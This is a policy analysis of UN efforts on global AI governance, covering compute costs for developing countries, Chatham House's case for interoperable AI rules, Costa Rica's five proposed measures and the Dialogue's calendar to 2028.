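| GPUs reportedly available in Africa for training on local-language data | Fewer than 1,000 | More than 50 times as many |

The estimate for a one-gigawatt data centre assumes the average efficiency of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. At $60,000 per accelerator, the data centre would cost about $36 billion, or 12 times the fund. If the UN paid half as much per accelerator, the fund would buy 100,000, only a sixth of the number in such a data centre.

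In Geneva, Guterres called public spending on AI capacity for developing countries a "rounding error" compared with the nearly half a trillion dollars of private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025. His own fund would equal 0.6% of that investment. Karim (2026) reports in *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* that Guterres complained in Shanghai that many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of private AI investment. The fund would do little to change this, so it makes little sense as a remedy for compute concentration.

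The fund makes more sense as a way to provide a minimum. The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked developing or small island countries. If the fund raised $3 billion and spent a fifth of it on hardware, it could buy 10,000 accelerators, or about 108 for each of those countries. The remaining $2.4 billion would leave $26 million per country for skills, data and testing. A hundred accelerators, a negligible number for Google, could greatly expand what a university in Lilongwe can do.

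### Ageing chips, weak grids and idle machines

The strongest reason not to spend more on hardware is that it loses value quickly. The world's AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued, the fund's 50,000 accelerators would fall from 0.3% of the world total to under 0.03% in two years. This would ruin a plan to compete with American companies. It matters much less to a hospital that needs a translation system, because the system will work as well in its third year as in its first if someone maintains the machines. A fund should still set aside money for replacements from the start, because the servers will eventually break.

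Electricity is a problem only in some places. At the 2025 average, 50,000 H100-equivalents would need about 80 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Spread across 92 countries, this is less than one megawatt each, which many could supply even though they could never host a gigawatt site. But a server room also needs uninterrupted power. Where the grid fails every day, renting computing power abroad would be wiser until the grid improves.

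Countries that pool computing power still depend on the chip suppliers. Most regional centres would probably buy Nvidia's chips, and the United States could refuse to license the next shipment, as it could for the Gulf states' much larger projects. A coalition could reduce this risk by buying from more than one chip designer, but its engineers would then have to maintain software for each. Cloud credits make a country more dependent because the supplier can switch them off. A country can become less dependent by building up skills and data, since a trained engineer can work with any supplier's chips.

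Idle machines may be the most expensive problem. Suppose an accelerator costs $60,000 to buy and install and lasts five years, or 43,800 hours. If researchers use it all the time, it costs about $1.40 an hour before electricity and staff. If they use it a fifth of the time, each hour of use costs nearly $7. If a similar chip rents for $3 an hour, buying is cheaper only when researchers use the machine at least 46% of the time, and electricity and salaries raise that threshold.

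Most institutions in a tier 0 country are unlikely to have enough work for a large cluster at first. They could rent computing time, track their use, and buy machines once demand is steady. A regional centre can reach that point sooner because it combines the demand of several countries. Data that must not leave the country and the risk of losing access to a foreign cloud are both good reasons to buy earlier.

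### How much compute a local model needs

Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than building one. Engineers often estimate the number of calculations in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Suppose a university takes an open-weight model with eight billion parameters and trains it further on ten billion tokens in a local language:

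6 × 8 billion × 10 billion = 4.8 × 10²⁰ calculations

An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second in this kind of work. One chip would need about 333 hours for the run, so a server with eight of them could finish in under two days. At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $1,000. Researchers would repeat it many times with different settings, but a hundred runs would still cost only about $100,000.

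Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 1,500 times as much computing, or about seven months on a hundred H100s. Few African languages have anywhere near 15 trillion tokens of text. For a language like Tigrinya, the shortage of text and of people to check the results is a bigger obstacle than the shortage of chips.

The Scientific Panel reached a similar view in a November 2026 paper on capacity-building. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, the Panel found that frontier models are not the only way to build AI capacity. It found documented benefits from AI made for specific tasks in health and farming. It also noted that countries can use test questions developed with native speakers to assess how well systems work in their own languages. Such tests need very little computing power.

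Small AI systems for specific tasks can also bring in money. Karim reports that AI monitoring of fisheries helped Kiribati, a Pacific island state, recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing. That sum would buy about 33 accelerators at the price in Cassava's plan, although Kiribati surely has more urgent uses for the money.

Modest compute is less likely to be enough once a service has millions of users. A government may adapt a model in two days, but it has to run the model every day afterwards. If 130,000 Kenyans used an assistant at once at the busiest time of day, and each accelerator could handle 100 conversations with a small model, the service would need 1,300 accelerators. Many of those would be mostly idle at night, when the government could use them to translate documents, sort letters and train the next version of the model.

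## Whether the UN can close the gap: Chatham House's analysis

A health ministry that gets accelerators from a shared regional centre still has to decide which AI systems are safe to run on them. Most of the evidence comes from other countries, where developers tested the systems under different rules and in different languages. In a comment published on 7 August 2026, a month after the Geneva Dialogue, Chatham House argued that the UN cannot end American and Chinese dominance in AI but can address this part of the problem by helping everyone else make their rules work together.

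The comment takes about three minutes to read and contains no new data, cost estimates or detailed case studies, so its value depends on whether each step of its argument is sound.

### The argument

1. The United States and China have most of the chips, compute and AI capability. Other countries depend on technology they do not control and have little influence over its standards.
2. The UN cannot bind the United States or China, or compete with Pax Silica and WAICO, the groups those two countries lead.
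3. Smaller coalitions of willing countries can still act.
4. If the UN links those coalitions, incompatible rules will cost governments and companies less.
5. Countries outside the US-China rivalry will then be in a stronger collective position.

Chatham House is right that the Dialogue cannot bind anyone. But PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) offers the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for something stronger. In 1953, the United States and the Soviet Union dominated nuclear technology, and a joint arrangement looked politically impossible. Four years later, the agency was operating, because both countries had decided that seeing what the other was doing was better than secrecy.

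This precedent should not comfort countries without compute. The agency's inspectors mainly check states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers choose which of their own civilian sites to open to inspection. A similar agency for AI might make the superpowers less afraid of each other but leave compute just as concentrated. PassBlue concedes that neither superpower shows much interest in letting a multilateral body into its AI labs.

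Besides compute coalitions, Chatham House recommends regulatory coalitions, in which governments, researchers, civil society groups and AI companies agree on practical standards for a shared problem. Its examples are watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-made content), deepfake detection and safeguards against AI-generated sexual exploitation material.

Its two models for these coalitions, the EU's AI Act and a proposed digital economy agreement among Southeast Asian countries, are less convincing. The AI Act is binding law backed by fines, and few other regions have institutions like the ones that produced it. The Southeast Asian agreement is mainly about digital trade and data flows. The G7's talks in June may be closer to what Chatham House wants. According to Tanner and colleagues, the talks covered child safety and the sharing of incident reports, and France brought in India, Kenya,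 South Korea, Brazil and Egypt.

Child safety looks like the easiest place to start. Guterres announced an AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva, and the Center on International Cooperation notes that child protection stood out among the themes the co-chairs recorded. Few governments want to argue against protecting children, and they can agree on a standard for detecting abuse material without agreeing on who should own the world's chips.

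### What interoperability means

AI rules, tests and reports are interoperable if countries can use them together even when they differ. According to the United Nations transcript, a facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization opened the Geneva session on safety by comparing this to travel adapters. Countries have different plugs and voltages, but a laptop works safely in all of them. The facilitator called a single set of rules "neither realistic nor entirely necessary".

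The comparison with electrical adapters makes the job sound easier than it is. Engineers agree on what a volt is, but two regulators may disagree about what makes a loan-scoring system fair, and a technical fix can't reconcile their views.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the session that without interoperability, developers can move to countries with weaker oversight, and it is hard to say whose law applies when a system causes harm across borders. He said small companies and researchers in poorer countries cannot afford to follow several sets of rules. Governments with little capacity may have to copy a dominant framework that does not suit them, or risk exclusion from trade, investment and data flows. He suggested linking regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, so that countries could run joint trials and share the evidence.

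Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the session, made the most specific proposal. She called it "minimal viable interoperability" and wanted countries to make progress on five things before the next Dialogue. She did not define them in detail, but they would mean roughly this:

- **Shared terminology:** regulators use words such as "incident" and "audit" in the same sense.
- **Comparable risk classifications:** a regulator can tell which of its own classes matches another country's "high risk".
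- **Consistent documentation:** developers describe a system's purpose, data and test results in a common format.
- **Interoperable incident reporting:** regulators can read and act on reports of failures in other countries.
- **Multilingual evaluation methods:** testers can check a system in an Indigenous or Creole language and compare the results with those in English.

Countries would introduce these at different speeds, depending on their capacity. She pointed out that 5G networks cover 70% of people in the Asia-Pacific region but only 12% in Africa. She said that rules that assume everyone has advanced connectivity, compute and specialist regulators would reproduce inequality.

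She also wanted to prepare for mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's tests, audits and certificates. Chatham House endorses the five measures but does not mention this step, which matters a great deal for its claim about costs.

Two speakers in the same session had already tried to match up frameworks, with different results. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said that Japan and its Southeast Asian partners had compared the G7's voluntary code for AI developers with a Southeast Asian framework for advanced models. They found many more similarities than gaps, and social or cultural differences explained many of the gaps.

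Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys was less encouraging. His company tried to build an AI model that would automatically match requirements across different rules, and found that even "transparency" had different meanings. In the international standard he cited, it means that people can explain what the model does, while in the EU's AI Act, he said, it means supplying evidence such as system logs. His summary of the Act is loose, because logging is a separate duty there, but this supports his point that a shared glossary is not enough. Someone has to compare the individual checks that each rule requires.

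The difference probably arises because Iida compared two voluntary frameworks written in general terms, while Ahmed compared detailed obligations. A shared glossary by May 2027 therefore seems realistic, but a comparison detailed enough for a company to rely on does not. A better AI model could produce a better first draft, but regulators would still have to agree that the draft was right.

Standards bodies could do much of this work. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* quotes Bilel Jamoussi of ITU, who called international standards the most practical entry point for cooperation in a field where consensus has been hard to reach. The head of the IEC, another standards body, said that linked standards give a company credibility and access to markets, and make it "more bankable", which may be the most valuable benefit for a start-up in Accra.

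### One product in two countries

Suppose a ten-person company in Nairobi builds an AI tool that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis and wants to sell it in countries A and B. Certification in country A costs $100,000. The table shows what entering country B might then cost. All the figures are invented to show how the savings arise.

| Step in country B | Separate rules | Costa Rica's five measures | The same, plus mutual recognition |
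|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the risk class | $5,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Write the technical documents | $20,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Run general safety tests | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Test on local patients and in local languages | $15,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Pay for an audit and certificate | $20,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $75,000 | $17,000 |

With separate rules, the company has to start again in country B. Country A may call the tool "medium risk" and country B "high risk", and the company has to hire a lawyer to find out what that changes. With the five measures, it can look up the matching class and reuse most of its documents, but country B can still insist on its own tests and audit. The saving is 25%, rising to 83% once country B accepts country A's general tests and audit.

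In ten countries, the company would pay $1 million under separate rules, $775,000 with the five measures, and $253,000 with both the measures and mutual recognition. Chatham House says common evaluation methods would let developers show compliance in several countries without duplicating certification. In this example, common methods alone would not prevent duplication, because each regulator would also have to accept results it did not produce.

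Mutual recognition has risks too. If country A's auditors are careless, country B accepts their mistakes. Companies will also look for the most lenient auditor, which is the problem Gill described. Country B should still keep its local tests, because a tool that works in Nairobi may fail on older X-ray machines elsewhere or give advice in a language it handles badly.

Linked incident reports would help much sooner. If a hospital in country A finds that the tool often misses tuberculosis in patients with HIV, country B's regulator could warn its hospitals within days instead of discovering the fault after patients have died. This requires a common form, a contact at each regulator and very little compute.

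### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

According to Chatham House, the Geneva summit produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" approach, which would connect existing governance efforts without creating a global regulator. In the UN programme, "Dialogue of Dialogues" is the name of a plenary session on the second day. The UN FAQ describes it as a part of the meeting that brought together messages from the other sessions. The UN's list of initiatives announced or launched around the Dialogue does not include a "Dialogue of Dialogues".

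The idea behind the "Dialogue of Dialogues" is older than the Geneva meeting. The UN's agenda, drawn from the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, includes the "interoperability and compatibility" of approaches to governing AI. According to CSIS, Guterres had also named interoperability between governance regimes as a goal of the Dialogue. Chatham House seems to have used the title of a session to describe the purpose of the whole process, so there would be no founding text or office for a government that wanted to join the "Dialogue of Dialogues".

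Speakers in the session broadly supported the approach, according to the United Nations transcript. Iceland's president said that governments, institutions and companies had issued many principles with similar aims but had not agreed on common standards or practical accountability. Brad Smith of Microsoft warned against a "patchwork" of rules that nobody could navigate. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications wanted AI governance to build on two decades of internet governance work, and told delegates not to be afraid of red lines.

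The moderator then asked Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, how the UN could connect these efforts. He answered that the UN had legitimacy because it included every country, and that it could serve as a reference point for processes such as the G7 and G20, using the Dialogue to take stock each year. He admitted that the UN first had to make its own work coherent. His answer describes a useful meeting, but it leaves open who would compare two countries' rules, who would pay for the work and what would happen if the countries disagreed about the result.

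Chatham House expects the AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub to encourage consensus and collaboration. The United Nations launched the Hub in May 2026 as a voluntary place to display initiatives, and it showed more than 350 commitments, announcements and projects around the Geneva meeting. The Hub could help a regulator in Peru find a partner in Kenya, but displaying their projects together would not make their documents compatible.

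### The comparison with the IPCC, ICAO and WHO

Chatham House says that the approach resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). It does not explain how, and the three bodies have very different powers.

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Assess climate research and publish summaries that governments approve line by line | Set rules or tell governments which policies to adopt |
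| ICAO | Adopt aviation standards that states must follow unless they give notice of a difference, and audit states' safety oversight | Fine an airline or ground its aircraft |
| WHO | Adopt health regulations that bind member states unless they opt out, and declare an international emergency | Punish a country that ignores the regulations |
| Geneva Dialogue | Bring governments and others together and publish the co-chairs' summary | Adopt standards, audit anyone or bind anyone |

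The IPCC comparison fits the Scientific Panel fairly well, since both assess research without making policy. The Dialogue has none of the powers listed for ICAO and WHO.

ICAO is still the most useful model for Costa Rica's proposal. Under the 1944 convention that created it, countries must recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness and pilots' licences if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. A country can refuse an aircraft whose certificate falls short. This mutual recognition works worldwide without a global regulator inspecting every aeroplane. But it depends on a treaty and decades of detailed standards, which AI lacks.

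*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2023 working paper from the United Nations University, warns against copying existing institutions. It recommends that the UN concentrate on building norms and consensus, because the UN has limited ability to oversee the technology itself. This advice supports Chatham House's modest aims better than the comparison with ICAO and WHO does.

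### What the co-chairs recorded

UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" that López and Tammsaar identified in the Co-Chairs' Summary:

1. AI holds significant promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Persistent divides in infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Closing them takes sustained investment, cooperation, and access to technology and resources.
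3. Respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children, matters throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Countries need to cooperate on "inclusive and interoperable approaches", and the UN is a distinctive place to do so because every country belongs to it.

The second area lists compute among the things some countries lack, and CADE reports that the summary also notes calls for more investment in it. But none of the four areas mentions that a few companies and countries own most of the world's compute, although this was one of Guterres's three opening warnings. The areas also include no funding amounts, deadlines or assigned duties. These omissions are to be expected, because the areas describe common ground among governments, including those of the countries and companies that own most of the compute.

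Safety and interoperability shared a thematic discussion in Geneva, but neither is one of the four areas. Interoperability appears only as part of the fourth, and the United Nations FAQ, which shortens the paragraph on that area, omits the word. Costa Rica's five measures are not in the four areas either, so governments have not endorsed them, even informally.

According to CADE, the civil society groups that wanted red lines in the summary also asked for a ban on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. That ban is not among the areas of convergence, though it might have been easier to agree on than a ban on biometric surveillance, which many governments practise. Few governments would publicly defend using AI in ways that worsen these threats.

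The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Countries that disagree about all three can still adopt a common incident form, but they will find it harder to decide which body should manage it.

### Which divide compatible rules would narrow

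Compatible rules do not redistribute chips, so a country with 100 accelerators would still have 100 after adopting all of Costa Rica's measures. Chatham House acknowledges that its approach cannot counter American and Chinese technological dominance. The title of its comment, which asks whether the UN can close the gap, therefore suggests a broader argument than the comment makes.

The effect on access would be small but positive. A company is more likely to offer a medical tool in Malawi if it can reuse documents it has already written for Kenya. The effect on adoption might be larger, because a hospital that can read reliable test results can better judge whether to use the tool.

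Most of the benefit would be in helping countries govern AI. A ministry with three technical staff cannot test every system it buys, but it can use another regulator's results if it understands the terms and trusts the method. It could also adopt a common incident reporting form instead of designing one. For the many developing countries without a national AI strategy, a good template would save months of work.

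According to the United Nations, Costa Rica's representative explained to the session why the distribution of compute still matters: "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." The countries and companies with the most compute have more influence over which risks researchers measure, which languages they test, which benchmarks others accept and which institutions count as competent to certify safety. If every country recognises tests from a few American, European and Chinese laboratories, but none recognises tests from Nairobi or San José, dependence on those few laboratories will grow even though the rules are compatible.

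For poorer countries, that makes the multilingual tests the most important of her five measures. Such tests need very little compute, so others could come to rely on a laboratory in Addis Ababa for Tigrinya, and recognition would then be mutual.

Large companies would also benefit from interoperability, which helps explain Microsoft's support for it. A company that sells in 100 countries saves far more from common documents than one that sells in two. The smaller company may still gain more in relative terms, because duplicate certification can keep it out of a market, whereas for Microsoft it is a minor expense. But easier entry also helps foreign competitors, so a Kenyan developer could lose customers at home while gaining the chance to win some in Brazil.

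Chatham House concludes that linked rules strengthen everyone else's position, but compatible rules alone aren't enough for that. Its "translation keys" let different regimes communicate while each country keeps its own requirements. This is good for sovereignty but puts no pressure on suppliers, which can still bargain with each country separately, however good the translation. Countries gain bargaining power by making the same demand together, as when twenty of them use the same standard contract clause.

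Interoperability could be a step towards bargaining power, because common documents would make it easier for countries to write a joint demand. The countries would then have to agree to use that power, and they would be negotiating largely with American and Chinese companies, which hold the evidence on their own proprietary models.

Legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! would start with universal access to AI technology, together with the ability to govern the terms of that access. After reading the national statements, they concluded that neither human rights nor basic governance principles would give countries a common understanding, but they thought access, a recurring theme, could produce commitments. Their reading fits what the G77 and China asked for better than Chatham House's does. Access is expensive, though, and a common incident form costs almost nothing, so there is a good case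 for pursuing the form in the meantime, as long as nobody presents it as a substitute for access.

### Chatham House's own warnings

Chatham House warns that its approach could worsen fragmentation if governments handle it badly. The Scientific Panel already counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument. If a Latin American coalition and a Southeast Asian one each design a "common" incident form, a developer has two more forms to fill in. Regulators could reduce this risk by adopting an existing form wherever one is good enough, even if another government wrote it.

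More than eighty countries are working on AI strategies or laws based on different philosophies. If the UN fails to coordinate, Oweke expects the leading countries to compete to have others copy their rules, because a country whose rules spread gains a lasting economic and strategic advantage. A small state would then choose between rulebooks much as it now chooses between American and Chinese AI models.

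Chatham House is also concerned about corporate influence. It would like future Dialogues to be held alongside two yearly Geneva events, ITU's AI for Good summit and the WSIS Forum, which would save money and attract companies. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) would provide safeguards against undue influence. But Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had reported that ODET would apparently depend on voluntary funding for this work, including from technology companies. If so, ODET needs safeguards of its own, such as a cap on what any one company may give.

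The proposed arrangement will also be unavailable next year, when the Dialogue meets in New York. The United Nations lists ODET as one member of the Dialogue's joint secretariat, alongside ITU, UNESCO and the Secretary-General's office.

The General Assembly created the Dialogue, so Guterres's successor will not be able to abolish it, but Chatham House fears that it could lose priority. Outsiders could easily miss this, because a new Secretary-General could leave posts unfilled or send a deputy to New York without announcing any change of policy.

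Chatham House, which is based in London and may be inclined to favour Britain, also thinks Britain could lead on interoperability, citing the country's AI safety research, Pax Silica membership and Commonwealth links. But Japan and its Southeast Asian partners already have a practical head start because they have compared two frameworks, and Pax Silica membership may not help Britain win over governments closer to China.

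In September 2025, Chatham House called the new UN bodies "mostly powerless" but thought they might set agendas and non-binding norms. It named a lack of money, US-China rivalry and the absence of enforcement as the main obstacles, and doubted that the UN could respond to a sudden AI crisis. Those obstacles remain. The August 2026 comment is more hopeful mainly because it proposes a smaller role for the UN, which would depend more on administrators and engineers than on power.

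### The calendar to 2028

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before the New York session | Costa Rica's proposed deadline for progress on its five measures; the Scientific Panel's next report |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second session of the Dialogue in New York, alongside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation |
| 2027 | Swiss AI Summit in Geneva |
| From September 2027 | High-level review of the Global Digital Compact |

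The new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors because they must hold consultations to get governments to agree on "common understandings" for the review. This time, small countries, the United States and China will all be able to withhold their agreement.

According to Oweke, the summaries from Geneva and New York feed into these consultations. A sentence about compute in the Geneva summary can therefore reach the review, but only if governments keep it at each stage.

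The United Nations places the review in the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 and runs for a year, so the dates other sources give are all possible. The Center on International Cooperation says September 2027, Oweke expects it slightly later, and Chatham House wrote in 2025 that states would assess the new bodies in 2028.

Finlay (2026) argued in September, in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists. That is partly true for interoperability. Costa Rica has supplied the list and a deadline, but as of early December no government or UN body has publicly taken charge of the work, and delegates meet in New York in about five months.
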